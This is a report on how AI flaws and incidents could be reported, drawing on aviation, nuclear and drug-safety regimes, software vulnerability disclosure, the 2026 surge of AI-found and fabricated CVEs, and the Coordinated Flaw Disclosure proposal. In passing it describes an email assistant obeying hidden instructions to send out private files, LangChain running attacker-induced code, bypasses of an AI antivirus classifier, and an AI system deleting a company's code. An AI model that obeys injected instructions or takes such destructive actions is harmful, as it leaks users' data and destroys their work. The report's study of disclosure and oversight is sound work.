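# Vulnerability disclosure and drug safety surveillance as models for AI reporting

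## What reporting systems are for, and how aviation and nuclear power do it

A reporting system lets people who see a product or machine go wrong tell someone who can do something about it. Airlines, nuclear plants, drug makers and software companies have used such systems for decades. Artificial intelligence has only the beginnings of one, although billions of people now use it. The basic questions of who notices that an AI system is flawed or harmful, and whom they tell, remain open.

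The person who notices a problem with an AI model may be an engineer at the company that trained it, a customer, a hobbyist who likes breaking chatbots, or the parent of a child who was harmed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and that many people simply use social media to share tricks that defeat a model's safeguards.

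Proposals for improving AI reporting often borrow from aviation and nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes research on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as possible models for overseeing AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2024 that an investigative safety board could trace the root causes of significant AI incidents. Whether these are the right industries to copy depends on what kinds of failures AI has, and the terms for those failures need careful definition.

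### Four words for what goes wrong

A **flaw** is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an AI system's stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It counts as a flaw even if no one has been harmed. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) mentions AI tools for legal research that invent material at high rates despite claims that they are "hallucination-free". Such a tool is flawed from the day it goes on sale, even if no lawyer has yet cited a case it invented.

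A **vulnerability** is narrower: a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose an AI assistant reads its owner's email and obeys instructions hidden in the messages. A stranger can then write to the owner and have the assistant send back private files. (Longpre and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that it belongs to the vocabulary of software security.)

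A **hazard** is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an **incident** is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. A coding assistant that can delete a company's files without a person checking its commands is a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites an incident in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

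Other fields define "incident" differently. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", but the same fire is an "accident" if it burns them. Wei and Heim also count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. Any reporting system should include near misses because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a hospital that recorded only incidents with major harm would have had very little to learn from.

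### The choices behind any reporting system

Gailmard and colleagues list six things that the designers of a reporting system have to settle:

- which events people must report, and which they may;
- what information a report contains, and how to submit it;
- who must report, and who may;
- how soon;
- who receives the information, and what they do with it;
- what penalties and protections apply.

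These choices conflict because a regulator that wants to learn from mistakes needs people to admit them, while punishing mistakes gives people a reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim looked at nine industries and concluded that systems that try to do both are rare. They suggest that a government that wants both may need more than one system; aviation has several.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia in poor visibility, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators then learned that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports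 Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives these events as the origin of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began work in April 1976.

The FAA, which makes and enforces American aviation rules, pays for ASRS, but NASA runs it and has no power to fine an airline or ground a pilot. Anyone may report an actual or potential aviation safety problem. The reporter's identity goes on a strip of the form, which NASA time-stamps and returns as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy of the strip unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Analysts then remove anything else in the account that might identify the people involved. If a report points to a hazard that someone could fix, NASA alerts the organisation responsible; in February 2026 it issued 36 such alerts, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. Many accounts go into a public database, though NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns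 that the agency does not verify them.

Reporters get something in return. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who breaks a rule and reports the event to NASA may still receive a finding of violation, but the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate. The conditions are strict:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
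- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it.

The stamped strip is proof that the report was filed. The immunity is limited. The FAA promises not to use the report itself, but it can still act on what it learns from any other source.

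Accidents go through a separate channel, where reporting is compulsory. According to Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, the company must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "immediately and by the most expeditious means available" and give the nature of the accident, the aircraft's position, the weather and any known damage. The duty also covers some events that may not hurt anyone, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB then investigates. It has no regulatory authority and lets outside experts and interested parties take part, which Wei and Heim say makes companies more willing to cooperate. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that operators, regulators and investigators must be separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

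It is hard to establish how much of aviation's safety record comes from this reporting. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, which credits decades of improvement in safety systems and training. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) repeats the common view that shared incident databases deserve much of the credit. NASA, assessing its own program, concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented, but says the program contributed considerably to specific changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against distractions at critical moments of a flight.

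### Nuclear power

Nuclear power relies less on goodwill. An American reactor's licence holder must report to the NRC under two rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives a plant one hour to report after it declares an emergency, four hours after it begins a shutdown that its operating limits require, and eight hours if one of its principal safety barriers has seriously degraded.

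Written reports come later. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* allows 60 days from the discovery of an event. The report must give the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known, how the safety systems responded, how the company plans to prevent a repetition, and any similar events it knows of at the same plant. It must be clear to readers who understand reactors but don't know this particular plant, because much of its value lies in what other plants can learn from it. According to NRC training material, reporting serves both to help the emergency response and to apply operating experience to how plants are run.

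Each plant's Technical Specifications set limits on how the plant may operate. With a few exceptions, the company must report any operation or condition that these specifications prohibit, so staff do not have to decide whether a departure from them was dangerous before reporting it. Ortega gives an example from 2024, when a plant's secondary containment, a structure that helps keep radioactive material in if the core melts, was out of action for eight hours. The company had to notify the NRC even though nothing suggested that the core was about to melt.

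The companies also inform one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and a counterpart, WANO, followed after Chernobyl, as INPO's Jeff Place recalls in Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO collects reports of trouble at each plant and passes them to the owners of others. Unlike the NRC, it also shares solutions that worked, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*. INPO's *member services* also include reviews by peers from other companies and confidential assessments. In return for this candour, INPO keeps its reports on operating experience from the public, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, an outside group, could not cite any.

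### What the two models assume

Both regimes depend on conditions that people in those industries can take for granted, including a limited set of licensed operators. Every organisation with a licence to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Aviation has many more participants, but its pilots hold certificates that the FAA can suspend, so a promise not to suspend them is valuable to pilots.

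Another is that trained people are present when something goes wrong. Of the 8,846 reports that ASRS received in February 2026, at least 92% came from pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers. They usually describe a discrete event with a time and a place. They also know beforehand what normal operation looks like, from an assigned altitude or a page of Technical Specifications, so they can recognise a departure from it.

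AI in general meets these conditions poorly. Aviation accidents share a "well-defined operational context", as *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* observes, whereas people can use intelligent systems in any context. *From Incidents to Insights* cites a case from a public database in which a helpline chatbot advised people with eating disorders to diet. The witnesses were the people seeking help, who had no training in what the chatbot was supposed to tell them and would not have benefited from immunity from a regulator.

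The company that runs a system can't count on seeing the failure itself, either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The paper also lists as unsolved the question of when a single AI incident begins and ends. If a chatbot gives the same bad advice to a thousand people, that could be one incident or a thousand. A reactor operator can look up whether a condition is allowed, but no document lists the acceptable answers to everything a person might ask a chatbot.

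A confidential reporting system can struggle to attract companies even in an industry with trained staff and discrete events, such as the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration modelled its system on ASRS and had NASA run it, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim expect AI developers to be hard to persuade too, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data. Labour unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. A working relationship as close as the FAA's with airlines might also raise fears that AI companies had captured their regulator.

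Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, are a better fit. They employ specialists who know their systems. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers run automated filters over a model's inputs and outputs, examine flagged exchanges more closely and periodically review the logs. Some of these companies already have similar legal duties to report. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

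Ortega proposes a way to supply the missing definition of normal operation. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, then find someone using it for coaching in an attack on an electricity substation. This would clearly be reportable because it contradicts the developer's claim.

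This comes close to giving a model its own Technical Specifications, except that the developer would write them. Ortega concedes that a developer would have a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release. The proposal also leaves open what to do about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. Ortega argues that frontier AI may soon threaten thousands of lives at once, as nuclear power and aviation can, and so needs similar reporting. That is a good reason to want fast reports from developers, but people outside the company will be the first to notice a great many AI problems.

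### Two other models

Software makers have long had to deal with outsiders who find security flaws they missed. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder reports a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it, and it is made public after a fix or a deadline. The finder needs no licence, need not work for the company, and can report a flaw before it harms anyone. A public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each known vulnerability an identifier. CVD seems well suited to a researcher who discovers that one odd string of text defeats the safeguards of several companies' chatbots. However, Wei and Heim point out that safety problems in an AI model may be harder to remove than security problems, which can often be patched.

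Pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of adverse effects of medicines in use, deals with harms that no single witness can recognise. A doctor whose patient has a heart attack after starting a new drug usually cannot tell whether the drug caused it, since people who take no drug have heart attacks too. The link may become clear only when somebody analyses many such cases together. A chatbot that worsened the mental health of a small fraction of its users would be hard to catch for the same reason, and even many complaints about it would not be enough. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that analysts cannot distinguish a more harmful AI system from a more widely used one unless they estimate exposure separately from harm.

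## How software vulnerabilities are disclosed, and the strain of 2026

Suppose a researcher buys a home router and finds that anyone on the internet can take control of it by sending it an overlong password. The router still works, so its owners haven't noticed the problem, and the manufacturer's tests missed it. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022), written for the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how a discovery like this divides people into those who know about the vulnerability and those who don't. Those who know must keep asking what they should do about it and who else needs to know, until they have nothing more to do and nobody else needs to be told.

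### From discovery to publication

The researcher first looks for somewhere to send a report. Many vendors, the companies and projects that make software, publish an address for security reports and rules about what outsiders may test. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. A good report gives the affected version and the steps to reproduce the problem. It often includes a proof of concept, a short program or input that demonstrates the attack.

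Someone at the vendor then triages the report. They try to reproduce the attack, check whether anybody has reported it before, and decide how urgently the vendor should fix it. This work takes skill, and much of it goes into reports that turn out to be duplicates or mistakes.

The reporter and the vendor keep the vulnerability secret while engineers write a fix. The maximum length of this period, called the **embargo**, usually depends on who made the report. CERT/CC's default is 45 days, whether or not the vendor has a patch by then. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, has long allowed 90. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) explains that if the vendor fixes the bug in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before it publishes the details, so that people can install the patch. An embargo may end early, for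 instance because attackers have found the bug themselves and its victims need a warning.

The bug also needs an identifier in the CVE catalogue. A **CVE Numbering Authority** (CNA), an organisation permitted to assign identifiers within a certain scope, provides one. SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025) put the number of CNAs at over 460. Many large vendors number the bugs in their own products. If the router's maker does not, the researcher can ask another CNA or use a public form run by MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the catalogue for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). An identifier such as CVE-2017-0144 contains only a year and a serial number, but it lets people be sure they are discussing the same bug.

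Next, the bug gets a **severity score** from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the product over the internet, whether the attacker needs a password or needs the victim to click on something, and how badly the attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. The answers form a short code, called the vector string, and a formula turns the code into a number. Under CVSS version 3.1, the router bug would get 9.8, which counts as critical. If the attacker had to be on the owner's home network, it would get 8.8, which counts only as high.

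On the agreed day the vendor releases its patch and an advisory, and the numbering authority publishes the CVE record. Within about an hour, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), automatically copies the record. NIST analysts have traditionally "enriched" each record with a severity score, the type of weakness, references and a machine-readable list of affected products. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that analysts spend most of their time on the product lists. Many organisations use software to compare these lists with the equipment they own. Without them, a company with hundreds of the faulty routers might not learn that it has a problem.

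### When many vendors share a flaw

The procedure is harder if the faulty code came from a chip maker that supplies a dozen brands of router. The first brand to publish a fix would show attackers how to break into the other eleven. The researcher may not know which brands use the chip.

When a bug affects several vendors, one may have deployed a fix before another has read the report. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can find the affected vendors, pass on the report and try to get them to agree on a disclosure date. Householder says that shared components have made such cases so common that it no longer helps much to treat them as a separate kind of disclosure. His proposed protocol tracks whether each vendor knows about the bug, has a fix ready and has deployed it. It also tracks whether the public knows, whether anyone has published a working attack and whether attacks have begun.

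Vendors can refuse an embargo or leave it. Each additional participant could also leak the vulnerability's details, which is a reason to keep the group small, but a vendor left out has no patch ready when the others publish.

A chip maker's fix protects people only after router brands build it into their own updates and people install them. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, found that the delay before companies build in a supplier's fix could greatly extend the life of a vulnerability. In July 2025 Project Zero therefore began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a bug, who received the report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but not the technical details. It hopes that companies further down the supply chain will ask about a fix sooner.

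CISA also coordinates disclosures. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, reports that CISA had used CERT/CC's online platform since 2020 and switched to its own on 17 September 2026, partly to better handle cases involving many vendors.

### Why there is a deadline

A vendor that learns of a bug privately has reasons to put off fixing it. The work takes engineers away from products that sell, a hurried patch may break other features, and an announcement is embarrassing. Customers don't know about the risk, so they can't reduce it by switching off the product or replacing it. But publishing immediately would show attackers how to exploit the bug before customers had a patch. A publication deadline gives the vendor time to prepare one without letting it wait indefinitely.

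The classic evidence that disclosure speeds up patching dates from 2010. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC with others from SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. They estimated that once a vulnerability was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

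The study was observational, so vulnerabilities that became public early may have differed in other ways from those that stayed secret. It also measured when vendors released patches, which customers may install much later or never. Still, the effect is large and in the direction one would expect from the vendors' incentives.

### What the law requires

For most of its history, CVD has relied on custom, and a vendor could ignore a report if it was willing to accept the publicity. Governments have started to change this. In 2020 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to publish policies for receiving vulnerability reports. Since April 2024 British law has required makers of connected consumer devices to say how people can report a security problem and when they can expect a reply.

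The European Union's **Cyber Resilience Act** covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Similar duties apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) policy, provide a contact address for reports and deal with vulnerabilities without delay.

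The reporting rules are closer to those for a nuclear plant than to traditional CVD, because the company must report a discrete event in its own product to an authority by a deadline. An outsider's report of a bug that nobody has yet exploited does not trigger the deadline. The important part of the Act for those bugs has yet to take effect.

### The surge of 2026

These disclosure practices were based on the assumption that serious vulnerabilities were hard to find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI then began using their models to look for bugs in important software. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from only 21 well-known organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, to exclude less reliable sources. The monthly record before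 the announcement was about 490, and the count rose to around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise to AI making bugs easier to find, but notes that more people may also have been looking for them.

The total number of disclosures has grown too. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In May the Inspector General's office projected more than 60,000 CVEs for the year, and in September *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) cited a forecast of 96,000. By 18 November the count had passed 100,000, above both figures (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

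Attackers exploit only a small fraction of disclosed vulnerabilities. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that in the first half of 2026 the security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help and confirmed attacks on 14 of them. That is 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general.

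CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* presents this as evidence that the threat level has not changed. That seems too optimistic, because if attackers exploit a constant share of a number that is doubling, the number of exploited vulnerabilities will double too. Attacks also come sooner. Joos reports that, among exploited vulnerabilities, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80. About 23% were attacked on or before the day of disclosure.

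One case from February shows how little time customers may have to respond. An AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a serious bug in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the bug within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven days. Google's researchers think attackers may be finding it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to discover new bugs themselves.

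### What this does to embargoes

An embargo works best if only one person has found the bug. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists this first among the assumptions that the security researcher Himanshu Anand believes no longer hold. People who give similar models the same code are likely to find some of the same bugs, and one of those people may be a criminal. A 90-day embargo then gives the criminal up to 90 days to exploit the bug while customers have neither a patch nor a warning.

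Project Zero also allowed customers 30 days to install a patch before it published the technical details of the bug. But the patch itself shows which lines of code the vendor changed, and an attacker can work backwards from them to the bug. This used to take skill and time. Silvanovich writes for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that it is now reasonable, if not quite accurate, to assume that attackers can exploit a bug as soon as its patch appears. Holding back the technical details therefore protects customers very little and may give them false confidence.

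Attackers with AI agents may need only a hint about a bug to exploit it before the patch is public. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents did this with an open-source bug, although the programmer knew only roughly what the bug was about. The risk is particularly high for large embargoes, where dozens of people know about the bug and a careless remark from any of them could give it away. Project Zero's early announcements are also riskier than they looked in 2025. The name of a product is a much weaker hint than the one the programmer had, but attackers can still use it to decide where to point their agents.

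Project Zero and Anthropic have both responded by shortening their deadlines. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time the company gives other vendors from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity bugs, and to 45 for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the new limits apply in 2027.

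The case for shorter deadlines is strong for vendors with the staff to meet them, but weaker for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. The same models that make quick fixes more urgent also increase the number of bugs these volunteers have to fix. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. By the time of VulnCheck's study, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which looks for bugs in important software, had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published CVE entries. Some of the remaining findings may be duplicates, mistakes or bugs still under embargo, but the gap suggests that finding bugs is no longer the slow part of the process.

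Others focus more on the people who have to fix the bugs. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues on behalf of the software company Red Hat that disclosure still needs a process run by people and based on trust, despite the speed of AI. OpenAI has published a five-stage plan for handling AI-found bugs, based on the case of the programming language PHP. Under this plan, a project's maintainers decide who learns of a bug first, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

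The two approaches can conflict. A maintainer can limit who hears about a bug but can't stop a stranger with a capable model from finding it, and a 30-day deadline won't protect users if nobody has had time to write the patch. Shorter embargoes will probably help only if vendors also get faster at checking reports, writing fixes and installing them on customers' machines.

### Vulnerabilities that don't exist

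AI also makes it easy to write a convincing report of a bug that isn't there. In late July 2026, dozens of new entries appeared in the CVE catalogue, many about SQLite, a small database program built into a vast number of other products. Several had critical severity scores, and Red Hat at first gave one of them 10 out of 10.

Researchers at the security company JFrog then checked six of the reports (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*). They downloaded the exact versions of SQLite named in the reports, compared the claims with the code and ran the supposed attacks. None of the attacks worked. In one report, the flaw was supposedly in a function that SQLite's developers did not add until years later. Another cited line 3,555 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. In a wider audit of 55 reports from the same account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, JFrog concluded that 54 were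 fabrications. The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified.

There is very strong evidence that the six bugs do not exist. The evidence that AI invented them is weaker because it rests largely on GPTZero, a program for detecting machine-written text, and such programs make mistakes. However, invented function names and line numbers are typical errors of language models.

The reports got so far because nobody handling them had to reproduce the bugs. MITRE's public form does not verify who submits a report, and the people who later add scores and product names can work from the description alone. Getting an entry removed is harder, and a post on the SQLite User Forum (2026) complained that MITRE accepts a CVE from anybody without validation but demands plenty before taking one down.

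In this case the correction was quick. On the day JFrog published its analysis, Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, wrote that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch, which also covered two other projects. But SQLite is famous, and its developers keep a public list of the vulnerabilities they recognise. A fake report about an obscure program with one part-time maintainer could go uncorrected for much longer. Berger also warns that if a company lets AI agents respond to new CVEs, the agents may try to patch code that does not exist.

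### Repairing the database

NIST's analysts used to catch some of these problems, but the NVD was in trouble well before the surge. Its contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024, and work almost stopped. NIST said it would clear the backlog by the end of that September. The Inspector General's office calculated that this would have required completing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never completed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. Even for bugs that attackers were already exploiting, NIST took longer in 34% of cases than the one weekday that the Inspector General's office considered reasonable.

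The office also tested whether severity scores depend on who assigns them. Three of its specialists scored a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two scoring each one. The two produced the same vector string for only 8 of the 69 vulnerabilities they managed to analyse (12%). Different strings can lead to similar numbers, so the final scores may have been closer than this suggests, and NIST pointed out that its own analysts get months of training. Even so, the score is unreliable for companies that sort by it to decide what to patch.

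NIST has since stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would concentrate on vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, those in critical software and certain other priorities. It still lists the rest, but may not add a list of affected products. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the numbering authority has supplied one. Customers may therefore have only the manufacturer's opinion of how serious an ordinary router bug is. CISA has moved in a similar direction. Kovacs (2026), in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*, reports that CISA has told federal agencies to rank vulnerabilities by real-world risk, and that it decided to end its weekly bulletin of new ones in September.

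Officials and lawmakers have proposed several further changes:

- **Better records.** In September CISA published a framework for improving the CVE programme. It suggests measuring, for example, what share of records meet defined standards and how often they need correcting, but sets no targets. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sceptical, partly because CISA had not released figures for the present state of the records, without which outsiders can't judge any improvement.
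- **A firmer legal basis.** The CVE programme came close to losing its funding in April 2025, when CISA extended MITRE's contract at the last minute. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, describes a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill.
- **Less duplicated work.** CISA has run its own enrichment programme since May 2024. The Inspector General's office found at least 21,000 cases in which CISA and NIST had done the same job on the same vulnerability, and told NIST to coordinate with CISA. It also recommended that NIST let vendors contribute product lists directly.
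- **Automation.** In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD. One question, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), was whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough. TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* adds that NIST wanted to know which tasks AI could take over and which people should still review. Comments closed on 13 October.

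The SQLite case suggests automating proof-of-concept tests first. Before a person reviews a report, a computer could install the version of the program named in it, run the proof of concept and check whether the bug appears. All six reports that JFrog tested would have failed. Some bugs need unusual hardware or appear only occasionally, so a failed test should not be enough to dismiss a report. Chatbot flaws may be even harder to check this way, because the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time.

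## Coordinated Flaw Disclosure: the 2024 proposal for AI

Products that use machine learning were hard to fit into the CVE catalogue years before ChatGPT. Their behaviour comes from training on examples, so when something goes wrong there may be no faulty line of code to correct. MITRE and CERT/CC had to decide case by case how to treat them.

### Three early cases

In 2019 researchers found that an email filter from the security company Proofpoint exposed scores that outsiders could use to build a copy of its model. MITRE assigned the problem an identifier, CVE-2019-20634, and published the entry in March 2020. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) calls it the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model.

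The usual labels did not fit the flaw well. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) files it under "Incorrect Comparison", a category for faulty comparisons, though the description mentions no comparison. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 3.7, which is low. Cattell and colleagues point out that an attacker would need a great many emails and their scores to build a useful copy.

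The antivirus company Cylance had a more serious problem with its product, which used a neural network to judge whether files were malicious. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber published an easy way to fool it. Cylance, which says it learned of this on the day of publication, sent customers a patch three days later. CERT/CC described the problem in a public note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), and CISA pointed administrators to the note in an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). But the note contains no CVE identifier or reason for its absence, and the severity score is blank.

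Cylance and CERT/CC also disagreed about whether the patch had worked. Cylance said it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability. CERT/CC thought the patch would stop the trick Skylight had used, but attackers could almost certainly find others. It did not expect an easy solution, because many machine-learning products share the same weakness. It advised customers to use other protections as well.

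The third product, LangChain, is a toolkit for building applications with language models. One of its components ran code that an attacker could get the model to write. MITRE gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2023-29374 in April 2023. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists "n/a" for vendor, product and version, but INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) has all the usual details: versions up to 0.0.131, a severity of 9.8, and the long-established weakness type "Injection".

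LangChain was the easiest case because the fault lay in conventional software around the model. Its developers could release a new version that didn't run unchecked code. In the other two cases, the problem came from the trained model itself or from what people could learn about it.

*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 talk by Spring (who had co-written the CERT/CC note), Galyardt and colleagues, suggests one reason the Cylance problem was hard to catalogue. They explain that CVE identifiers are for vulnerabilities in particular products or protocols, not whole categories of weakness, and ask whether an identifier for a machine-learning flaw should go to the algorithm or to the trained model. An algorithm that thousands of products use looks like a category, while a trained model inside one antivirus program looks more like a product. The Cylance problem had features of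 both, since Skylight's trick worked on one product but relied on a weakness common to many.

### How model flaws differ from software bugs

A router has a bug if an overlong password lets a stranger take it over. But one spam message in an inbox is almost no evidence of a flaw in the spam filter, because everyone expects it to miss some. Cattell and colleagues say that even thousands of missed messages may lead only to an update of the training data. A report is much more useful if it gives a repeatable way to get past the filter. Some errors, though, are so bad that a developer won't accept them even once. Someone has to judge where each failure falls between these extremes.

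Reports about hosted models are hard to check. Most consumer models run on the vendor's servers, where users can't see which version answered them and the vendor may change the model at any time. Once the vendor has fixed a problem, nobody outside the company can reproduce it. JFrog could expose the fake SQLite reports because it could download the exact versions they named, but outsiders can't download last month's version of a hosted chatbot. CVEs for hosted services of any kind are rare.

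Fixing a model may also mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose. Even then, the fix may only make a bad output less common. It can also be hard to know how much a flaw matters. CSET's *Securing AI* notes that published attacks on machine learning tend to ignore practical obstacles such as poor lighting, noisy data and the difficulty of getting access to the system. It therefore recommends that people who disclose vulnerabilities try harder to provide working attacks.

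Many of the most important problems with AI are not vulnerabilities under MITRE's definition. A hiring model that marks down women does not threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, and neither does the helpline chatbot that recommended dieting. Complaints about bias are also easy to dispute. A critic can pick examples that make a fair model look biased, and a vendor can dismiss a sound complaint by citing statistics that nobody else can check. Cattell and colleagues cite Facebook's moderation system, which combines models and human reviewers under rules so intricate that outsiders struggle to tell a violation from an understandable mistake.

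Flaws in published models are easier to reproduce than flaws in hosted ones, but harder to fix. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can keep an exact copy and reproduce a flaw indefinitely. The developer can't recall the copies, and if it releases a better version, people who have built products on the old one need not switch. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* warns that an AI system may be difficult to update if it depends on a specific version of somebody else's model.

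Old router software also stays in use for years, but a router owner who installs the patch is safe. When a model's weights are published, the people most interested in a flaw may be those who want to exploit it on their own machines, and they have no reason to install a fix. An embargo still gives companies that use the model time to add filters or replace it, but it doesn't stop a criminal who already has a copy.

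### How the procedure would work

**Coordinated Flaw Disclosure** (CFD) is a proposal by Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee. Cattell belongs to AI Village, a group that runs AI hacking exercises at the DEF CON security conference. Ghosh and Kaffee work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* describes CFD as the "minimum changes" needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. Accepted flaws would go into a new catalogue, Common Flaws and Exposures.

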